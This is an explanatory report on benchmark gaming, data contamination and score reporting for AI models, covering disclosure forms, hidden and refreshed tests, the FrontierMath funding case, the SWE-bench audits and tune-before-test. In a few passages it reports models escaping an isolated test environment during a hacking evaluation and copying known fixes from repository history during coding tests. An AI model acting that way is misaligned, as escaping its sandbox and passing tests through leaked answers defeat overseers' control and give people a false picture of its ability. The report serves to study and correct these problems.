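Angulo and colleagues found that system cards described test settings less often than benchmark papers did, the opposite of what they had expected. On average, a system card gave one of the five details they looked for. They point out that a card covers dozens of tests in limited space, so developers may have left details out without meaning to hide anything.

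The zeros also overstate the change since 2024. A company got no credit for an overlap check that its card described for a different benchmark, and the 12 cards came from only four companies. The coders agreed on 65 percent of their ratings in the main group of documents, and one of the paper's authors settled the disagreements. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but neither the index nor this audit is evidence that developers now normally report overlap.

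### Surveys of researchers

Anonymous surveys could reveal practices that researchers leave out of their papers. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists put the rate of selective reporting at 67 percent. The paper suggests that machine-learning researchers could easily run a similar survey, but no one seems to have published one.

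*Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* reports how authors at two leading conferences ran their experiments, with response rates of 36 and 49 percent. Most respondents had tuned their models' settings, typically by trying fewer than 50 versions, and most had tuned the older methods they compared them with. If they answered accurately, this is reassuring about the fairness of those comparisons. But the survey had no questions about misconduct, so it can't show how many authors dropped unfavorable results.

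The survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) received usable answers from 327 researchers who had recently published on language processing, about 5 percent of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 88 percent agreed that the field focuses too much on optimizing benchmark performance. On average, respondents predicted that 65 percent would agree.

That gap matters because people follow a norm partly because they think others accept it. If researchers underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts, they may keep pursuing scores that few of them value, much as Baidu's engineers relied on a rumor about other groups' accounts. But the sample was small, mostly academic and recruited heavily through Twitter. Someone can also dislike the focus on benchmarks without thinking that anyone games them.

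### How companies report scores at launch

In one week around the start of September 2026, four companies released models and published their scores on DeepSWE, the programming benchmark that researchers used to build MaxxBench. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 67.4. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, warns against ranking the models by these scores, because the companies tested them under different conditions and only partly disclosed those conditions. The top three might be tied anyway, because a score near 75 percent has a standard error of about 2 points even on a test with 400 tasks.

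On tests like this, the score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, limits its time and controls whether it can retry. Marie cites research in which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 10.7 points with no change to the model.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks, never solves 30 percent, and solves the remaining 20 percent half the time. It will score 60 percent on average with one attempt per task, but about 69 percent with four attempts if the best one counts. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell whether the higher score comes from extra attempts or a better model.

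Companies also include scores they did not measure in their comparison tables. Google and Meta said they took many rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from the rivals' own announcements. OpenAI's table repeats whole rows of Anthropic's figures, which suggests that OpenAI copied them. Marie sees nothing wrong with this if the company names the source and the test conditions match. These conditions often differ, as shown by two companies' results for the same models on the AutomationBench test.

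| Model | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

Opus 5 leads in both tables, by 7.3 and 3.6 points. But each model scores more than 23 points higher in Meta's table than in Anthropic's. Someone who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost 20 points ahead. Marie thinks the companies probably used different test versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

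This difference could arise without either company gaming the test. But borrowed scores make gaming possible, because a company can run its new model with the latest harness and the highest effort setting while showing older or weaker results for its rivals. Such a table would overstate the new model's lead even if every number in it were accurate.

Some companies disclose doubts about their own scores. Ganhotra notes that in April 2026, OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorization to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software tasks. Anthropic reported in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged some problems in three similar tests. Both companies kept the scores in their announcements. Disclosing these doubts is more honest than staying silent, but it also suggests that a company can acknowledge possible contamination without expecting to lose much.

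Companies also report results from tests that nobody else can run. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on an internal programming test, up from 68.5 percent for its predecessor, but published no scores for rivals and no description of the tasks.

### Checklists and published code

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors to assess their own papers using a checklist, which includes a question about whether they have supplied the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. In the checklist printed with *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), one "yes" comes with a note that a figure has no error bars because there was no straightforward way to calculate them. The explanation is reasonable, but because of answers like this, a count of "yes" answers would overstate compliance.

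Reviewers and conference organizers could enforce such checklists, but in 2021 *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* described the requirements as "never binding", whereas some psychology journals reject papers that fail to meet reproducibility standards. Rewards may also work. At one journal, the share of papers with public data rose from 3 to 39 percent after it began awarding badges for openness, although other changes at the time might have contributed.

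Angulo and colleagues audited 19 benchmark papers from a NeurIPS track and found that only four fully described their test settings. That count does not measure compliance with the checklist, which contains different questions. Conference rules also do not apply to a company that announces its scores on its own website.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, propose a more demanding form. They surveyed sciences that use machine learning and found 294 papers in 17 fields affected by leakage, a broader term for errors that let a model use information it shouldn't have. Their "model info sheets" take researchers through eight types of leakage. The sheets could catch honest mistakes before publication, but only if journals or conferences require them.

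Published evaluation code would help readers trace differences like those on AutomationBench. Leaderboard operators could refuse scores submitted without it, but Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, warn that the lack of standard guidelines threatens the transparency of leaderboards themselves. There seems to be no count of how many developers publish such code, but Wan lists limited reproducibility among the weaknesses of companies' evaluations. Developers usually face no penalty for omitting the code. Even complete code would not show what data the model had learned from, since it covers only how the developer tested the model.

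### A disclosure form for each score

A developer's statement that it decontaminated its training data covers only one way answers can reach a model. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five. A model may have trained on the test questions, on the documents used to write them, on later news that gives away the answers, or on very similar questions. It may also find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

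On their proposed form, whoever publishes a score marks each of these as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The form also covers the test settings, separate results for different groups of questions, and whether others can generate new questions by the same method. Each score gets its own form, rather than each benchmark, because a benchmark's makers can't know what a model will look up during someone else's test.

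In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI said most of the agents had already worked out the correct answers, which anyone could derive from the benchmark's published code. A check for overlap between the training data and the benchmark might have found nothing wrong.

Other reporting standards include some of the same items. STREAM, written for tests of chemical and biological risks, has more detailed items on settings but none on contamination. Evaluation Cards, a general format for reporting results, have one line on contamination. Developers can ignore these proposals, like Angulo and colleagues' form, without penalty. Software can flag a weak entry, such as a claim of control without evidence, but it can't detect a false one. Nobody has yet measured how well developers complete the new form.

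### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't mention, steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would also report a score on that part. Companies' internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard.

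To see why the second score matters, suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are faulty because they check for details that the instructions leave out.

| Model | Sound tasks solved (of 70) | Faulty tasks passed (of 30) | Overall score | Score on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 3 | 59% | 80% |
| B | 49 | 15 | 64% | 70% |

B leads overall, but A is better on the sound tasks. B's success on tasks with hidden requirements is also a reason to suspect that it was exposed to the solutions. The score on the sound tasks is trustworthy only if whoever selects those tasks doesn't know which models do better on them. Otherwise a developer could pick the subset on which its own model does best, which would be another form of selective reporting.

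Nobody enforces Ganhotra's proposal yet, and leaving out the audit trail carries no set penalty. Leaderboard operators could require a trail for entry, and customers could demand one before buying. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores were a routine factor in choosing models, so customers have some influence. Nobody has measured how many leaderboards provide an audit trail. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it reported that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken but did not publish its verdict on each task, so other developers can't use that audit to calculate a second score.

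### Does disclosure burden open projects most?

Small open projects have fewer people to fill in forms and run overlap checks, and many build on models whose training data they have never seen. Their openness also makes mistakes easier to find, as with Soofi S. A closed company can meet a reporting requirement with a short assurance that nobody can check. Strict reporting rules might therefore expose the mistakes of careful open teams but not those of their closed rivals.

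The reply is that good rules require only what a group can know. Under Zhang and colleagues' proposal, a project that releases its training data has complied, and outsiders can check for overlap. On Angulo and colleagues' form, a group can answer "unknown" if it gives a reason: nobody could verify the answer, the group didn't check, or it is keeping the answer confidential. A university team that builds on someone else's model can honestly say that nobody could verify the answer, but the company that trained the model usually can't.

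Disclosure carries a risk of exposure. Whether a developer still benefits from disclosing depends on how readers treat unexplained scores. Suppose five groups report the same score, inflated by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and each can prove how much its own score is inflated. If readers subtract the average, 4 points, from every unexplained score, the two groups with the least inflation gain by disclosing. The average among the remaining groups is then 6, so the third group gains by disclosing too, and this continues until only the group with the most inflation has not disclosed. If readers subtract nothing from unexplained scores, no group gains by disclosing.

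Whether groups disclose also depends on how burdensome it is to provide proof. If the burden is equivalent to losing 3.5 points for each group, only the cleanest group will disclose. Open projects can provide proof more easily because their data are already public, while a closed company would have to reveal trade secrets or let in an auditor. Discounting unexplained scores would therefore put more pressure on closed companies.

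Governments could also require disclosure. Wan reports that companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average on the transparency index. This is weak evidence that the code changed their behavior, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

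## Hidden tests, fresh tests and audits

Reporting rules leave the benchmark unchanged, but operators can also change the test itself by hiding its questions, replacing them regularly, auditing them for faults or giving every model the same practice before testing. These remedies may make gaming less rewarding or easier to detect, but developers may start gaming a different test. Comparing what developers do before and after a remedy is a rough experiment on whether anyone can change how the field behaves.

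### Keeping the questions secret

The operator of a held-out benchmark keeps the questions private and runs each model on them. Questions that never appear online can't reach a model through a web crawl, so secrecy removes most of the gain from contamination. Secrecy is less effective against training on the test task, because developers usually know the subject and format and can write similar questions to train on.

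Hidden questions still leak information through the scores, especially when the test is small. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model that solves 25 percent of such questions. The luckiest version would score about 0.7 points too high on a hidden test of 10,000 questions and about 9 points too high on a test of 50. Operators can limit submissions, as ImageNet did, or report only clear improvements in score, as the Ladder does.

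Hidden test questions can also leak when a closed model is tested. The model runs on the company's own servers, so the test's operator has to send the questions there, and the company could save them and pay experts to write the answers. In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter who had earlier called this unlikely said he had become less sure. He still put the odds against it at two to one or better, because of bad publicity, possible whistleblowers and internal privacy rules. His estimate is a guess, since outsiders can't inspect the companies' logs.

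*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing every model in a sealed, supervised environment. This would stop test questions from leaking, but companies would have to run their most valuable models on machines they don't control.

### FrontierMath and its funder

The operator may also give one developer access that others lack. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of just over 25 percent. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. The public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

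According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

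Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in the comments on the LessWrong post and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

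Several commenters objected that a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out test-set reuse. OpenAI could have compared versions of a model on them, which its rivals could not do. But choosing the luckiest version can't explain the reported jump. If a model's true success rate were 2 percent, the best of 1,000 equally good versions would score only about 5 percent on 300 problems. A score of 25 percent required either a much better model or training on the problems.

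The holdout set can distinguish between these explanations, but it can't detect mild inflation. With 50 problems, a model that can solve 25 percent will usually score between 13 and 37 percent, so the test would expose a true ability of 2 percent but not a score inflated by 5 points. Withholding the solutions is a fairly weak barrier. A commenter found job advertisements, apparently for FrontierMath, that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. If solving a problem costs about as much as writing one, a company could buy all 50 solutions for $15,000 to $50,000.

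The deal gave one competitor an advantage that readers of o3's score could not have known about. But Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far when they write in *The Benchmark Trap* that it "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Nothing in the arrangement shows that the score was false, and Epoch had planned an independent check.

After OpenAI's role in FrontierMath was exposed, Epoch changed what it discloses, but OpenAI kept its access. Notes to Epoch's 2026 data, which Our World in Data reproduces, state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A hidden test like this lowers the gain from gaming for most developers, but it may raise the gain for a developer with privileged access, because rivals can't prepare in the same way.

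### Fresh questions and live contests

An operator can also replace the questions before developers learn them. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and each month the operator replaces the oldest 100. A developer who memorizes every question after its first use will know 400 of them. If the developer's model can solve half of the new questions, it will still score 90 percent.

That is still a large gain from gaming, but the operator can now detect it, because the model will get all of the old questions right and about 50 percent of the new ones, a gap far too large to be chance. Replacing all 500 questions every month would remove the gain, but it would take five times as much work and leave the operator no repeated questions for checking whether one month's test was harder than the last.

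Writing new problems is expensive. At the rates in the FrontierMath advertisements, adding 100 problems a month would cost $30,000 to $100,000 monthly in authors' fees alone, although easier questions would cost less. Wohnig and colleagues say LiveBench, a benchmark updated monthly, has shown that renewal slows leakage, but they warn that the benchmark depends on one team's willingness to keep updating it.

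Live competitions give evaluators a free supply of new questions. The AIME, an American mathematics exam for high-school students, has new questions every year, and a model released before the exam can't have trained on them. But each exam has so few questions that Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, had to combine two years' exams for a total of 60. On a single exam of 30 questions, two models that score around 80 percent would have to differ by about 20 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. And if a company reports this year's model's score on last year's exam, the model may have trained on the questions.

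Kaggle contestants can win only with their hidden scores, whereas developers of language models can choose which contests to advertise.

New questions can also favor some models without any gaming. Wohnig and colleagues criticize Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organizers kept only questions that five models had failed. Suppose models A and B each solve half of the candidate questions, and a benchmark contains only those that A fails. A will score zero, while B may score close to 50 percent. The exam's filter similarly makes any new model look better than the five that the organizers used.

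Whoever writes secret questions has considerable power, which outsiders can't easily check. Wohnig and colleagues want many independent reviewers to share that power. In their design, PeerBench, reviewers publish a digital fingerprint of each test in advance and release the questions after retiring them. Anyone can then confirm that nobody altered the test, and look for bias. Wohnig and colleagues had built only a prototype when they published the proposal, so it doesn't yet show how developers would respond.

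Regularly replacing the test questions lowers the gain from contamination and makes contamination more likely to be detected. It has little effect on training on the test task, because a developer can use last month's questions to practice for next month's.

### Saturation and contamination

A hidden test may also stop being useful because all the leading models do equally well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this problem, which they call saturation, in 60 language-model benchmarks. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculated

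S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when their scores clearly differ. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with S at 0.7 or above.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test questions, and they conclude that hiding the questions does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, a difference that large could have arisen by chance about 6 percent of the time. The study also compared saturation at only one point in time, so it can't show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

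The measure is open to question because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a test of 10,000 questions had 100. If the top scores on such a test are 90 and 88 percent, S is about 0.8, which counts as highly saturated. With the usual standard error, the two models are 4.5 standard errors apart and S is practically zero. When they tried the usual version, the benchmarks' order changed little, but only 18 percent stayed in the same saturation category.

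Even a larger study with a better measure would not show whether secrecy prevents gaming, because saturation and contamination are different. Adults would saturate a children's spelling test without having seen the words beforehand. Models can likewise reach the top of a hidden test because they have mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is a good sign in that case. Contamination can even reduce saturation if only one developer's model has memorized the answers, because its score then stands apart from the rest.

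Saturation strengthens the incentive to game a benchmark, because tightly bunched scores can start the race in Chen and colleagues' model. Even an uncontaminated hidden test may therefore give developers more reason to tune their models to it once it is saturated.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it, and must change the code to pass tests it has not seen. Some of these tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 13, 2024) presented these 500 tasks as a more reliable measure of programming ability.

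Companies soon routinely reported Verified scores in launch announcements, even though the tasks and their solutions were public. Researchers warned about this early. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which about a third of successful solutions involved answers already in the problem description or comments. It also cites a 2025 study in which models recalled which file needed changing in up to 76 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for projects outside the benchmark.

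On February 23, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4 percent). Many had tests that required a detail the instructions left out, such as a particular function name. Because OpenAI audited the tasks that were hardest for models, the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark was probably lower.

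These flaws increased the advantage of contamination. A model that had not seen the solutions would score about 84 percent if it passed every task except the 82 flawed ones. The best reported score had already reached 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier. Further gains would increasingly have to come from tasks with unstated requirements, where having seen the original solution helps a great deal.

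OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the instructions did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the setting had been added in a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months.

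OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. All three produced details they could hardly have guessed. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix, including its line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized.

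In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts revealed each problem description piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. Every model did so for more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recalled part of the solution or its tests for more than 18 percent. The second figure is stronger evidence of memorization, because someone who knows a project well might guess the rest of a problem description.

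All three companies' models probably learned the answers from public code, since developers commonly train models on such code and the benchmark's projects are among the best known.

### What the withdrawal changed

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI's audit also discredited its own model's score and a benchmark it had created.

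Other organizations only partly followed OpenAI's recommendation to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that developers were switching to Pro and that CAIS would use it for its public comparison. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the older benchmark "Flawed" but still lists scores for it. Anthropic still used Verified for Claude Opus 4.7, after memorization checks that *SWE Atlas* (2026) also mentions.

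OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor, a benchmark from the company Scale AI with longer tasks in several programming languages. When OpenAI tested models for contamination on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to July 8, 2026, less than five months after OpenAI had recommended the benchmark.

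Broken tasks, not contamination, prompted this second withdrawal. Human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the tasks broken, which is hard to reconcile with the high score of 80.3 percent. In 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the main fault was tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass. A model that solved every sound task and passed every lenient one would score 75.3 percent. To reach 80.3 percent, it would also have to pass at least 37 tasks with other faults, such as unstated or misleading requirements. The model that scored 80.3 percent might have guessed what the tests required, remembered the solutions or found them during the test.

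Some models found solutions during the test. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that Pro's public test environments could contain a project's later history, including the human programmer's fix. A model could look up the fix with ordinary commands, without having memorized it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from this history.

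Benchmark makers can close this leak with little effort. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding faults in systems that run across many computers, reports signs that GPT-5.4 was looking up the known fix in 102 of 360 attempts. After the researchers deleted the later history, the number fell to 4. This is the clearest before-and-after result for any of these remedies, but it concerns a model's behavior during a test and doesn't show that developers changed how they train.

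By September, developers had moved on to competing on DeepSWE, and four companies were advertising their scores. Two Chinese models did worse when researchers altered its tasks. Ganhotra sees a repeated pattern in which a fixed benchmark becomes popular, scores approach the maximum and a newer one replaces it.

The audits discredited two tests, which reduced what developers could gain from gaming them, and made faults in the tests much easier to see. But OpenAI named no company that had gamed either benchmark on purpose, and customers still wanted a programming score. The audits mainly led developers to switch to a new benchmark. This is little evidence on whether the field has a tipping point, because a push against gaming that ends with each benchmark may be too brief to reach one.

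### Equal practice and agreement between rankings

Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, tune-before-test can remove the incentive to game benchmarks by giving every model the same tuning before scoring. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* reports the method's effect on the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks order each pair of models:

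τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal practice. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24 percent of model pairs differently before the practice and 12 percent after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

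Greater agreement does not prove greater accuracy, because practice might have erased real differences between models, leaving a ranking that mostly reflects their size. To check this, the researchers measured how well each model predicted new text from 2025, which none could have seen in training. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this task before any practice closely matched the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78. Practice therefore seems to reveal existing differences between these models. For instruction-trained models, the match was much weaker, with an average τ of 0.51.

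The results also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. An evaluator who chooses the material can therefore influence the scores.

Their alternative needs only one solved example and no other correct answers. The model first practices on that example to learn the format. It then answers each test question many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer. Models trained on half of a test did almost as well on the other half, so they were not just fitting the questions they had practiced on. But if a model had memorized answers earlier, this procedure could reinforce them.

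Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. These versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher than the original's. After all the models had equal training on the task, the gap almost vanished, although versions trained on a stronger model's answers kept a lead. Much of the published improvement apparently came from familiarity with the task.

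Of these remedies, tune-before-test has the best evidence that it lowers the gain from training on the test task. But these studies changed how researchers evaluate existing models, not how developers build new ones. The ranking study included no model above 14 billion parameters, and it required practice questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. Some companies also don't let outsiders train their models, so researchers can't yet apply the method to the commercial competition where the rewards are largest.

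### How many tasks a developer must rig

Operators of suites with many tasks can also make gaming harder by how they combine the scores. The calculation in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and changes no other scores. The table shows how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put the median model first on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

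| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Matching or beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is the average share of models that a model matches or beats on each task. It is harder to rig than an average score because it ignores the size of a lead. Suppose a suite has ten tasks and 22 models. The leader scores 80 on every task and always comes first, while another model scores 60 and always comes eleventh. Under average scores, the weaker model can catch up by training on five tasks, because it trails by 200 points in total and each perfect score adds 40. Under mean win rate, it would have to train on all ten, because a score of 100 counts for no more than a score of 81.

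These figures describe typical models, most of which are far from the top, and a close rival needs much less. If the second-best model on MMLU averages one point less than the leader, it needs 57 more points across the 57 subjects, so gaining 30 points in each of two subjects would be enough. But the assumption of perfect scores makes rigging look easier than it is, because the largest Garlic model still got a fifth of MMLU's questions wrong after training on them.

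Mean win rate also has the drawback that adding weak models can change the order at the top. The suite HELM originally used mean win rate, but partly for this reason, its operators chose average scores for a new version in 2025. Average scores give a more stable ranking that is easier to interpret, but they protect less against gaming.

A harder ranking rule makes gaming take more work, and may make detection more likely because the developer has to train on more tasks. But this helps only if each extra task adds real work. A developer who adds a copy of MMLU to the training data gets all 57 subjects at once, so gaming all of them takes no more work than gaming 16, whatever the averaging rule.
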